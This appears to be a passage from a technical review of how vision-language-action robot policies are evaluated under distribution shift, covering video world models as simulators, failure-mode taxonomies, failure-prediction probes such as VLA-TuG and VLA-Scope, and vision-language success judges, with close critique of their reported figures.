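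The benchmark has 335 recordings of four tasks: picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. People operated the robots or used their own hands in 275 of them, and a version of π0.5 controlled the robot in the other 60. The human-operated recordings last about two minutes each, and roughly 40% of the individual manipulation attempts in them fail, so a model that always shows success will often be wrong.

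Duan and colleagues scored seven video models from 0 to 100 on four measures. For the first, a vision-language model judges whether the outcome is right, for instance whether the fruit is in the gripper. The other three are how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths, image quality around the point of contact, and agreement between cameras. When 119 people compared pairs of videos, their preferences matched the scores 88% to 93% of the time.

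All seven models tracked the robot arm or human hand better than the objects. In the first 30 seconds of the human-operated recordings on one robot, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm's path and 29.1 for the objects' paths, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. This gap makes sense because the actions largely determine where the arm goes, while the objects' movement depends on whether and how the gripper touches them. In one generated video, the arm moves almost as it did in reality, but the drawer it closed in reality stays open.

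Errors also build up over time. On the same robot, GE-Sim 2.0, the best model overall, had an outcome score of 72.5 in the first 30 seconds but 60.3 over the full recordings. Cosmos 3's score fell from 53.1 to 33.4. Veo is not among the seven models, and its rollouts last only eight seconds. However, the Gemini Robotics Team acknowledges that Veo has similar trouble with contact and small objects, and shows a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

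One explanation for the invented successes is the training data. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a video model is trained on few missed grasps or slipping objects. It can learn that an object rises whenever a gripper closes near it and lifts.

Li and colleagues tried to correct this without recording new failures. They altered the end points of recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, and had their model generate videos of the altered movements. A second model, trained on human judgements of faulty videos, scored these videos, and they used the scores to train the first model further. In 160 test cases with altered movements, the share of videos with a physically implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

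They also used the model to predict the success rates of four VLAs on three tasks, with an ordinary simulator as the reference. The average error was 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model. The baseline's predictions roughly followed the line 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate, so it would predict about 9% success for a policy that never succeeds. Overestimating weak policies matters in tests of unfamiliar conditions because a shift can turn a strong policy into a weak one. If real success fell from 90% to 10%, the baseline would predict a fall from 91% to 18%, understating the drop.

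### Is the right ranking enough?

A developer choosing between two versions of a policy may only need to know which is better. A video model that underestimates every success rate by 15 points still ranks them correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore measures video models used for evaluation mainly by how well predicted success agrees with real success across policies.

Some recent models do very well on this measure. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a video model that ranked eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT exactly as the LIBERO simulator did, with an average error of 2.8 points. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates for six policies correlated with real ones at 0.983, based on 90 real sessions per policy. That model received the actions recorded in the real sessions, which makes the task easier. For instance, if a robot missed an object and tried again, the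 recorded second try may reveal that the first one failed. A developer who wants to avoid real tests would not have these recordings.

Agreement also depends on which policies the researchers compare. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that gets into new situations. Unfamiliar conditions are likely to produce such situations.

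Testing shifts requires a video model to rank conditions for one policy, and a model that ranks policies well may not do this well. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) examined this with 60 pairs of scenes in the RoboTwin simulator. The scenes in each pair differed only in an object's position, orientation or size, but the policy's success rates on them differed by at least 30 percentage points when the researchers selected the pair. Seven video models then predicted which scene was harder. The table shows how often they were right, counting ties as wrong. DW05 best matched the simulator's success rates across policies, with a correlation of about 0.6.

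| Change | Best of the seven models | DW05 | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 30.8% | 95% |
| Size | 75.8% | 28.8% | 100% |

The predicted differences were also too small in 400 of 420 cases. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's actual success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four video models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, where a small change in the scene has a large effect, and they did not test Veo or PrimeSim. Still, the results are good evidence that the defenders' argument works better for choosing between policies than for finding the conditions under which one policy fails.

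### Which shifts can be tested this way

The case for generated scenes is strongest for changes in appearance.

| Shift | Edited images (RoboART) | Video models |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Useful predictions, but edits leave shadows unchanged | No separate test |
| Background and distractors | Useful predictions | Good agreement with rebuilt scenes |
| New object to handle | No test | Correctly predicted as the hardest change, but policies hard to tell apart |
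| Position, orientation or size | Useful prediction for table height | Often wrong about which scene is harder |
| Camera position | No test | No test |
| Mass and friction | Impossible if the image stays the same | Doubtful |

The lack of camera tests is a serious gap, because moving the camera hurt performance more than any other visual change in LIBERO-Plus. To make such a test, an image-editing model would have to redraw the whole scene from a new angle while keeping every object in the same place, which is much harder than adding a cloth.

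Video models may be unable to test changes in mass or friction for a more basic reason. If only an object's weight changes, the model receives the same first image and commands, so it has no basis for predicting a different result. Veo also generates its images from the commanded poses, so it would probably miss the lag that heavy objects cause in PhyDEX's throwing tasks. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that RoboART can't find such weaknesses and suggest physics simulation instead. Even when the difference is visible, as with a soft paper cup, the outcome depends on contact, which WorldOracle found the models handle poorly.

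## Sorting failures by what the robot did wrong

The test suites and ★-Gen group failures by the change that preceded them. Researchers can also group them by failure mode, meaning what the robot visibly did wrong, such as missing a grasp or taking the wrong object.

One shift can lead to several failure modes. With MESA's new object categories, π0.5 sometimes completed a wrong task and sometimes completed none. Robots can also fail in the same way under different shifts. They took the wrong object in MESA, after the instruction changed in LIBERO-Plus, and after the camera viewpoint switched in experiments by Xing and colleagues.

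An experimenter knows what changed because she changed it, but when a robot fails in someone's home, the change may be unknown and the failure itself is often the only evidence.

### Overlapping labels on a low-cost arm

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors. They fine-tuned the policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran each policy 20 times per task, for 320 rollouts in total. Three of the policies are VLAs (π0.5, SmolVLA and Wall-X). The fourth, ACT, learns only from demonstrations, without vision-language pretraining. π0.5 succeeded in 56% of rollouts, Wall-X in 51%, ACT in 34% and SmolVLA in 33%. The experiment included no deliberate shift, so sorting by shift would put all 181 failures in one group.

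Yu and Qiu sort them into four modes:

- Grasp instability: the gripper never gets a firm hold, or the object slips.
- Repetition loop: the arm repeats movements without making progress.
- State mismatch: the policy carries on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by transporting an object it failed to pick up.
- Precision misalignment: the robot does everything else right but misses a tight fit, such as a pen holder.

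| Policy | Failures | Grasp instability | Repetition loop | State mismatch | Precision misalignment | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 53 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 8 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 54 | 50 | 51 | 38 | 4 | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 39 | 39 | 39 | 24 | 0 | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 35 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 8 of 26 |

According to the paper's method, each failure gets a single primary mode, but the table contains 489 labels for 181 failures, or about 2.7 each. *SO-101 VLA benchmark* (2026), a set of critical reading notes on the study, points out this contradiction and the lack of a published labelling protocol. The 59 failures at packing snacks into a box each have the first three labels, and π0.5's only failure at moving a pen has none.

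Under these definitions, the labels almost inevitably overlap. If the gripper misses a snack, carries nothing to the box and then starts again, that one mistake gets three labels. Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the dominant source of failure, but grasp instability and repetition loops each appear in more than 90% of every policy's failures, so they do little to distinguish the policies. State mismatch distinguishes them better. It appears in 98% of ACT's failures and 46% of π0.5's, and much of the difference comes from a task of sorting coloured blocks. The reading notes link the decline to stronger vision-language pretraining, which is plausible, but the four policies differ in many other ways.

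The recovery counts have a similar problem. Any failure event during a rollout is supposed to count as a recovery opportunity, so 181 failed rollouts should contain at least 181 opportunities, but the table has only 127. If we take the counts as they are, π0.5 and Wall-X recovered in 16 of 65 opportunities and the other two policies in three of 62, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The gap between π0.5 (31%) and Wall-X (21%) could easily be due to chance.

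### Letting language models find the categories

Yu and Qiu chose their categories in advance. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, instead derive categories from recordings of failures, in four steps:

1. A program starts at the video frame where the failure happens and works outwards in both directions. It keeps a frame only if its content differs enough from the last frame kept.
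2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks at these frames and writes a likely cause.
3. A language model groups the written causes into named clusters. It repeats this with differently worded prompts and merges the results into one taxonomy.
4. The language model assigns each failure to the clusters that fit, or marks it as an outlier.

They checked the method on RoboFail, a collection of failed kitchen tasks that experts had already sorted into eight modes. A language model judged that 76% of the written causes for simulated videos matched the experts' explanations, and 57% of those for real videos. To compare the two taxonomies, a language model also scored the similarity S_ij between each discovered cluster i and each expert mode j, from 0 to 1. Coverage is the average, over the N expert modes, of the best match for each:

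coverage = (1/N) Σ_j max_i S_ij.

The merged taxonomy had a coverage of 1.0. The reverse measure, which averages the best match for each discovered cluster, was 0.92.

A taxonomy can have perfect coverage even if many of the model's explanations are wrong, because coverage requires only that every expert mode has a matching cluster. If the model attributed half of all dropped pots to bad planning, the taxonomy would still include a cluster for drops, but it would make them look half as common as they are. The model's task was also easier than it would be with a VLA, because RoboFail's robots follow written action plans that were available to the model.

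The most useful result comes from a wheeled robot that navigates offices. All its recorded failures were collisions, so in one sense they shared a single mode. The method grouped them into clusters with names such as "thin protruding objects" and "featureless surfaces", which describe the surroundings more than the robot's behaviour. It had in effect sorted the failures by cause, even though no experimenter had introduced the causes.

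Gupta and colleagues could therefore use the clusters to decide where to collect more data, which they couldn't have done with a cluster called "missed grasp". They collected 40,000 more training samples around such objects and walls, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected uniformly reduced it only to 34%. They also gave the list of clusters to a vision-language model used to detect imminent collisions. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, rose from 67% to 77% in familiar surroundings and from 41% to 50% in another building. Neither experiment involved a robot arm.

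Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no single taxonomy is correct, and other researchers divide failures differently. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision–Language–Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses categories such as temporal drift, symbol-grounding failure and execution slips. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* divides problems into perception, planning and control. *FAER*, by Song, Liu and colleagues, separates small manipulation errors, such as a grasp three centimetres off, from failures in long tasks, such as cleaning a room. Some of these categories are visible in a video, but others, such as perception problems, require inferring why the robot acted as it did, so two observers can agree on what happened but disagree on the category.

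### Ten modes and an early warning

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) assign each failure only one of ten modes. They also record a failure time, usually the earliest point when the mistake that caused the failure is visible. Their dataset has 3,180 simulated episodes, and they ran another 399 rollouts on a real arm. Gemini 3.5 Flash assigned the modes and failure times from the videos for about one cent per failure.

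The table shows the seven most common modes, each as a percentage of failures. In the LIBERO-10 tests, something blocked the main camera's view in half of the episodes. LIBERO-X is a newer suite with several levels of shift.

| Mode | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-10 | GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-X | GR00T N1.7, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck or no progress | 24.5 | 30.2 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Object dropped or knocked away | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
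| Grasp failure | 17.3 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 56.7 |
| Wrong final pose | 13.6 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Wrong destination | 13.6 | 8.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Not properly opened or closed | 7.3 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Wrong object | 0.0 | 1.8 | 37.0 | 1.2 |

The two policies failed in similar ways on the same tasks, while GR00T N1.7's failures varied greatly between settings. It rarely took the wrong object on LIBERO-10, but did so in more than a third of its failures on LIBERO-X. How often a mode occurs may therefore depend as much on the tasks as on the policy. The first four modes in the table occurred in every setting, so a developer can't tell from the setting which of them to expect.

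The paper's detector, VLA-TuG, is a probe, a small network that reads the policy's internal activations. At each decision, it takes the average activations for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction from one layer of the policy. It uses these and its memory of earlier steps to produce a failure score and a probability for each mode. Training treats every step of a failed rollout up to the failure time as a warning sign and leaves out the later steps. Podolinsky and colleagues reason that a probe trained on the later steps would learn to recognize rollouts that have already failed instead of ones that are about to fail.

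A failure counts as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure time. The score is the average share of failures caught in time as the false alarm rate goes from 0% to 40%. A detector that caught failures only as often as it wrongly flagged successes would score 20. The table compares VLA-TuG with two versions of SAFE, an earlier probe, on unseen tasks.

| What is unseen | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
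|---|---|---|---|
| Individual LIBERO-X tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| Combinations of familiar elements in LIBERO-X | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| A whole LIBERO-X skill, such as stacking | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| LIBERO-10 tasks, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10 tasks, GR00T N1.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| Tasks on the real arm | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 30% is its relative improvement over SAFE-LSTM on unseen skills, or about nine points. On new combinations, its detector beats SAFE-MLP by less than a point. On the real arm, no detector scored much above 20.

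### Did the error bounds hold?

VLA-TuG sets its alarm threshold with a procedure meant to guarantee both a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If no threshold meets both targets with enough confidence, the procedure returns none. With targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, it found a threshold in seven of 14 runs on LIBERO-X. All seven thresholds met both targets on new episodes of familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, five of the seven met the false alarm target and four met the detection target.

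With false alarm limits set from 15% to 50%, VLA-TuG stayed within the limit on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of the runs where it produced a threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues report at most 21% for ordinary conformal thresholds, although their own results include one case of 29%. The comparison also favours VLA-TuG because it leaves out the runs where it produced no threshold. Across all 14 runs, VLA-TuG produced a threshold that stayed within the limit in four to six, depending on the limit, and the conformal methods did so in none to four.

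Part of the remaining advantage comes from caution. With a 20% limit, VLA-TuG's thresholds gave about 10% false alarms on familiar tasks, while the conformal thresholds gave 18% to 19%. This left VLA-TuG more room for error on unseen tasks. Its more cautious thresholds also caught fewer failures in time (37%, against 62% for one of the conformal methods), though returning no threshold is still safer than returning one that doesn't work.

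VLA-TuG is less successful at identifying the mode. For LIBERO-X, Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest modes until seven classes remained, so a random guess would be right 14% of the time. At the first alarm, the probe identified the right class 34% to 36% of the time on familiar tasks and 20% to 26% on unseen ones, averaged over the classes. On unseen tasks, the right class was among its top three 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. On unseen real-arm tasks, its first choice was right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These accuracies are too low for a robot to choose a specific correction automatically, but a developer could make the robot stop whenever any of the top three classes is dangerous.

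### Fourteen failures from one arrangement

The same visible failure can also have different causes inside the policy. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to try to tell these causes apart. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites the policy's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method gives a feature a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including in episodes not used to choose the name. If "gripper about to close" is active and "gripper near the bowl" is not, the method reports an early decision to close.

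In one experiment, a real robot running π0.5 had to stack two cups inside a third. It failed in 14 of 22 attempts, and all 14 failures came from one arrangement of the objects. Sorting by condition would put them all in one group, but at least four failed on the first cup and at least six on the second. The best monitor detected all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, where the attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise. Its AUROC was 0.70, with an interval that just includes 0.5, the value for random guessing.

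In simulation, the features were much better for detecting failures than for identifying their type. With objects moved and turned, the monitor for π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.991. But the method identified the right type for only a third of the failures it detected in π0.5, and for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same features did about as well, with 16 of 48. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another.

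### When the labels are wrong

Both the clustering method and VLA-TuG's dataset rely on a vision-language model to interpret videos of failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well such models do a simpler job, deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The benchmark has 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 600 of them simulated and the rest real. It scores models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model recognises, so guessing gives 0.5.

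The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model exceeded 0.60. Five models built specifically to detect robot failures did no better than the general models they came from, and most did worse. One of the five, from *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), which focuses on robots that carry out the wrong task, scored 0.50. Another, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81%, but about 80% of its original test cases were failures. FailBench tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, and it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

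Navasardyan and colleagues also examined a small share of the errors by hand, mostly those of Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model. It usually detected when the robot took the wrong object, but often missed slips, empty grasps and misplaced objects, and it tended to default to success when the video was unclear. They describe these patterns as an impression, not a measurement.

If the impression is right, such errors would distort both ways of sorting failures. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts with new objects and 100 with greasy handles, and fails 40 times in each set. It takes the wrong object in every failure with new objects and lets the object slip in every failure with greasy handles. A model that judges the videos detects 90% of the wrong-object failures and 50% of the slips, and labels 10% of successes as failures.

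| Shift | True failures | Failures caught | Successes called failures | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 40 | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Greasy handles | 40 | 20 | 6 | 26 |

This model's balanced accuracy averages 0.80 over the two sets, slightly better than the best result in FailBench. But its labels make new objects look much harder than greasy handles, when the robot failed equally often with both. Slips make up half of the true failures but only 20 of the 56 that the model catches. The model also labels 12 successes as failures, and anyone who sorts the reported failures by mode will have to invent a mistake for each of these.

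In a simulator, the success rule can remove this source of error by determining whether a rollout failed. The rule usually can't identify the failure mode, though, and FailBench didn't test mode identification. For VLA-TuG, the effect of wrong mode labels depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Random mistakes would make the probe look worse than it is, because some of its correct answers would be marked wrong. But if Gemini regularly labels slips as placement errors, the probe can learn to do the same, and those answers would be marked correct. Comparing a sample of Gemini's labels with those of several people would show which kind of mistake it makes.

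## Noticing a shift and predicting a failure in VLA-Scope

Researchers can also use a simulator's success rule to check, on a single set of rollouts, whether the easiest shifts to notice cause the most failures. Zhu and colleagues did this in September 2026 with VLA-Scope, a program that monitors OpenVLA without altering it. Its first stage classifies the scene as familiar or shifted, and its second stage estimates the rollout's risk of failure.

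### How the two stages work

The experiment uses the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Each task has 50 familiar inputs, plus 20 shifted rollouts in each of seven categories that match those of LIBERO-Plus. This gives 500 familiar inputs and 1,400 shifted rollouts in total. A rollout fails if the robot hasn't finished the task after 220 actions.

Zhu and colleagues trained VLA-Scope on nine tasks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every task had been the test task. The monitor was therefore always tested on a new task, but it had already seen all seven categories of shift on other tasks.

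The first stage runs once, before the robot moves:

1. OpenVLA processes the opening image and the instruction, and VLA-Scope condenses the resulting internal activations into a list of 8,192 numbers.
2. A classifier uses the list to label the input familiar or shifted. This step is called the gate, because only inputs labelled shifted go on to the second stage.
3. Another classifier picks the most likely of the seven categories.

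The second stage starts at the tenth action and updates its estimate as the rollout continues. After k actions, the estimated risk of failure is

risk = σ(w · [c, aₖ, mₖ] + b),

where c is the predicted category and aₖ summarises the commands so far: how far they move the hand, how much the movement changes from one command to the next, and how often the gripper switches between open and closed. The last input, mₖ, is the average of OpenVLA's internal activations from step 10 to step k, compressed into a shorter list. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and training on rollouts with known outcomes sets the weights w and b. All seven categories share the same weights. A risk above 50% counts as an alarm.

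Averaging the activations makes the estimate much steadier. From one step to the next, the estimated risk changes by 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 when the model uses only the current activations. The first stage takes about two milliseconds of computing time and each risk estimate takes about one, while OpenVLA needs about 180 milliseconds per action.

### Which shifts the first stage detects

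| Category | Detected as shifted | Category correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 61% | 84.5% |
| Light | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Language | 85% | 100% |
| Noise | 89% | 90% |
| Background | 91% | 94.5% |
| Robot state | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Camera | 100% | 97% |

The two columns measure separate decisions, since the category classifier ran on all 1,400 shifted inputs, whether or not the gate had flagged them. It identified all 200 reworded instructions as language shifts, including 30 that the gate had classified as familiar.

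Layout shifts may be hard to detect partly because of the choice of tasks. The LIBERO-Spatial tasks differ mainly in where objects are placed, so the classifier has to flag altered layouts without flagging the ordinary layout of a test task it wasn't trained on. The shifts may also be hard to detect because they can be small. In LIBERO-Plus, they either add unrelated objects or move the target without breaking the relation that identifies it, so a bowl described as next to the cookie box stays next to the cookie box. Moving the bowl changes only a small part of the image, unlike moving the camera, which changes nearly all of it.

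Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of the first stage on the image alone and on the text alone. The image-only version flagged 18 of the 200 language shifts (9%), close to its false alarm rate of 6.2%, as expected when the image hasn't changed. Adding the text raised the number to 170. Detections in the other six categories fell by 18 in total, including a drop from 133 to 122 for layout, so the net gain was 134.

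The image-only version still assigned the right category to 157 of the 200 language shifts, probably by elimination. The category classifier always outputs one of the seven categories, and language is the natural choice when the image looks normal.

The text-only version flagged 440 shifted inputs and 100 familiar ones. Flagging every reworded instruction and every ordinary instruction from two of the ten tasks would give exactly these counts. The test task is always new, so its ordinary instruction is new too, and a classifier can mistake it for a rewording. Zhu and colleagues multiply the gate's text features by 0.005, presumably to limit such mistakes.

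The high detection rates also depend on training with examples of the same seven shifts. A simpler detector that measured only the distance to the nearest familiar input reached an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.945 for the trained classifier. Neither detector was tested on a kind of shift outside those seven, such as a mirror, where the trained classifier could lose much of its advantage.

### Do the missed shifts matter?

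The gate missed layout shifts most often, but these caused the fewest failures. OpenVLA failed in 27.5% of rollouts with layout shifts, compared with 77.5% of those with camera shifts, which the gate always detected. Its failure rate averaged about 44% across the other five categories.

The gate missed 216 of the shifted rollouts (15%), but these included only 45 of the 649 failures (7%). The high failure rates of the easily detected categories can explain only part of this difference. The gate apparently also tended to miss the milder shifts within a category. Every category had a failure rate of at least 27.5%, so at least 59 of the missed rollouts should have failed if they had been typical of their categories.

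The gate is still not a good failure detector, because it flagged 580 of the 751 successes (77%) as well as 604 of the 649 failures (93%). Detectors that look for unusual observations also flag many successes with other policies. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) found that two of these detectors flagged 42% and 46% of successful rollouts.

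The link between detection and failure also looks weaker in larger tests. The table compares VLA-Scope's detection rates with the failure rates Fei and colleagues measured on the LIBERO-Plus tasks based on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Category | Detected by VLA-Scope | OpenVLA failures, LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT failures, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 61% | 59.3% | 6.1% |
| Light | 72.5% | 87.7% | 1.7% |
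| Language | 85% | 72.3% | 19.5% |
| Noise | 89% | 88.0% | 3.7% |
| Background | 91% | 49.6% | 2.7% |
| Robot state | 93.5% | 96.3% | 60.0% |
| Camera | 100% | 100% | 11.7% |

OpenVLA fails far more often on LIBERO-Plus than in VLA-Scope's rollouts, at least partly because LIBERO-Plus leaves out tasks that most policies solved. Background is now the mildest category, yet VLA-Scope detects it 91% of the time. The rank correlation between detection and failure is about 0.61 for OpenVLA and 0.39 for OpenVLA-OFT, but with only seven categories, either could be due to chance. Whether a camera shift leads to failure depends heavily on the policy. If an operator of OpenVLA-OFT treated each detected camera shift as a warning of failure, 88% of the warnings on these tasks would be false.

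### When moved objects are the easiest to flag

Layout changes are sometimes easy to flag, and they sometimes cause many failures. In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) built a check that also uses only the first image and the instruction, but they trained it on whether rollouts succeeded instead of on whether the scene had changed. Depending on the result, the model proceeds with the task, reasons about the scene first, or doesn't attempt the task.

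The VLA-Scope tests use the small model SmolVLA on the LIBERO-PRO shifts. Adding up the results for the four suites gives 120 rollouts per row.

| Version of the task | SmolVLA's failures without the check | Refused by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 18% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 26% | 20% |
| New object attributes | 48% | 44% |
| New environment | 79% | 64% |
| Changed task | 98% | 98% |
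| Moved objects | 100% | 99% |

On LIBERO-PRO, moved objects caused the most failures and the most refusals, the opposite of the layout result in VLA-Scope. LIBERO-PRO's position test always moves objects, while a LIBERO-Plus layout shift may only add clutter. What the detector learned also differed between the two tests, so we can't tell from the results which difference matters more.

Training on outcomes also changes which inputs a detector should flag. VLA-Scope's gate should flag every reworded instruction, and it flags 85% of them. The check by Izzo and colleagues should refuse a paraphrase only if the robot would fail, and it refuses paraphrased tasks about as often as the originals. Across the six versions, its refusal rate rises with the failure rate. A detector that responds only to changes in the scene couldn't produce this pattern, because it would treat a harmless paraphrase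 the same as a swap that makes the robot fail.

### Predicting failure as the rollout unfolds

VLA-Scope predicts failure only in its second stage. Zhu and colleagues evaluated this stage on all 1,400 shifted rollouts, including those the gate had missed. No rollout had finished by step 60, so the first three rows of the table cover the same rollouts.

| Actions so far | AUROC | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Successes still running |
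|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.685 | 59.9% | 36.1% | 751 |
| 30 | 0.768 | 58.1% | 13.9% | 751 |
| 60 | 0.850 | 70.7% | 12.5% | 751 |
| 90 | 0.911 | 80.1% | 11.9% | 598 |
| 120 | 0.924 | 86.4% | 15.9% | 226 |
| 160 | 0.840 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 25 |

The robot's first ten actions barely improved the failure prediction. A version of the predictor that used only the predicted shift category reached an AUROC of 0.674, and adding those actions raised it by about 0.01. Most of the improvement between steps 10 and 30 came from fewer false alarms, while the share of failures flagged stayed roughly the same.

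After step 60, successful rollouts begin to finish and leave the comparison, while all 649 failures run for the full 220 actions, so elapsed time alone helps predict failure. Of the 674 rollouts still running at step 160, 649 fail. A timer that raised an alarm at that step would therefore be right 96% of the time, but it would leave little time for a correction.

Zhu and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.919 halfway through each rollout. This figure is less useful because nobody knows during a rollout how long it will last. Every failure reaches its halfway point at step 110, but a success that takes 100 actions reaches it at step 50, so the predictor has more evidence about the failures than about most successes. The results at fixed steps avoid this problem.

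At step 60, removing the averaged activations lowered the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.791, and removing the action features lowered it to 0.834. Among the action features, changes in movement from one command to the next mattered most. These changes were typically larger in failed rollouts, which is consistent with a robot that keeps correcting itself. Zhu and colleagues describe rollouts in which OpenVLA issued lifting commands as if it held the bowl when it didn't. Gripper switching was about twice as frequent in failures, but removing the gripper features slightly improved the prediction.

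The value of knowing the shift category is less clear. Adding it to the action features alone raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.791. Zhu and colleagues don't report a predictor that uses the action features and averaged activations without the category, so the category could add even less to the full predictor. Replacing the category with a description of the instruction lowered the AUROC to 0.657, probably because the model learned which training tasks were hard and this didn't carry over to a new task.

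At step 60, the full predictor also did better than retrained versions of an earlier detector from *SAFE* (2025), the best of which reached 0.806.

The AUROC of 0.850 covers all seven categories together, and Zhu and colleagues publish no separate figures for each. If one rollout failed after a camera shift and another succeeded after a layout shift, the category alone usually ranks them correctly. Because the combined figure includes these easy comparisons, the AUROC within a single category may be lower than 0.850. The results also don't show whether failures are easier to predict under a camera shift than under a layout shift.

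### One decision or a continuous alarm

The false alarm rate of 12.5% at step 60 applies only if the robot ignores every earlier alarm. A robot that stops at its first alarm would get much worse results.

| Rule | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk above 50% at step 60 | 459 of 649 (70.7%) | 94 of 751 (12.5%) | 83% |
| Risk above 50% at any point up to step 60 | 542 of 649 (83.5%) | 381 of 751 (50.7%) | 59% |

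Counting earlier alarms catches 83 more failures but also flags 287 more successes. Of the 381 successes that were flagged, about 271 already had an alarm at step 10, when the predictor has little information beyond the shift category. Ignoring the first 20 or 30 steps would therefore probably remove many false alarms, but would also delay warnings. A higher threshold early in the rollout might do the same.

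The monitor that Mahato and Ren tested on OpenVLA had a similar fault. Its repeated false warnings on unaltered scenes took up only 2.6% of steps but were spread out enough to keep interrupting the robot.

In two of the errors, the evidence by step 60 was ambiguous enough that an observer might well have made the same mistake. Under a lighting shift, the robot paused briefly while grasping, which coincided with a risk of 51.6%, just above the threshold. It then secured the bowl and finished at step 103. Under a background shift, the robot was making small, ordinary-looking movements and the risk was 42.1%. It then barely moved from about step 68 to step 180 and ran out of time.

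### Failures that never reach the second stage

The gate reduces the number of failures that the full system can catch, because the 45 failures among the missed shifts never receive a risk score. If the second stage flags 71% of the remaining 604 failures at step 60, the full system catches about 66% of all failures.

A larger gap is that VLA-Scope makes no failure prediction for a rollout when its gate correctly labels the input as familiar, yet OpenVLA also failed often in Mahato and Ren's unaltered scenes. *EqC* (2026), which proposes a detector trained on outcomes, points out that robots often fail in ordinary conditions because an object slips, something blocks the view or small errors build up.

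A risk estimate takes only about a millisecond, so computing time is no reason to skip it in familiar scenes. Zhu and colleagues would first need to train and test the second stage on familiar rollouts too, because its published results cover only shifted ones.

### Applying the results to other policies

Success rates depend on the policy and the sample. OpenVLA, an older policy, succeeded in 54% of VLA-Scope's shifted rollouts. On a sample of 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts in *SAFECAST* (2026), it succeeded in 29% and π0 in 64%. For a policy that succeeds under most shifts, as π0.5 does on LIBERO-Plus according to *Is Success All You Need?*, a shift alarm predicts failure even less reliably.

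The second stage may also need different inputs for newer policies. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so a sudden change between actions can reveal that it is correcting itself. π0 and π0.5 output actions in chunks, and the actions within a chunk are likely to change smoothly even when the plan is wrong. Changes between chunks might be more informative, but VLA-Scope hasn't been tried on such a policy.

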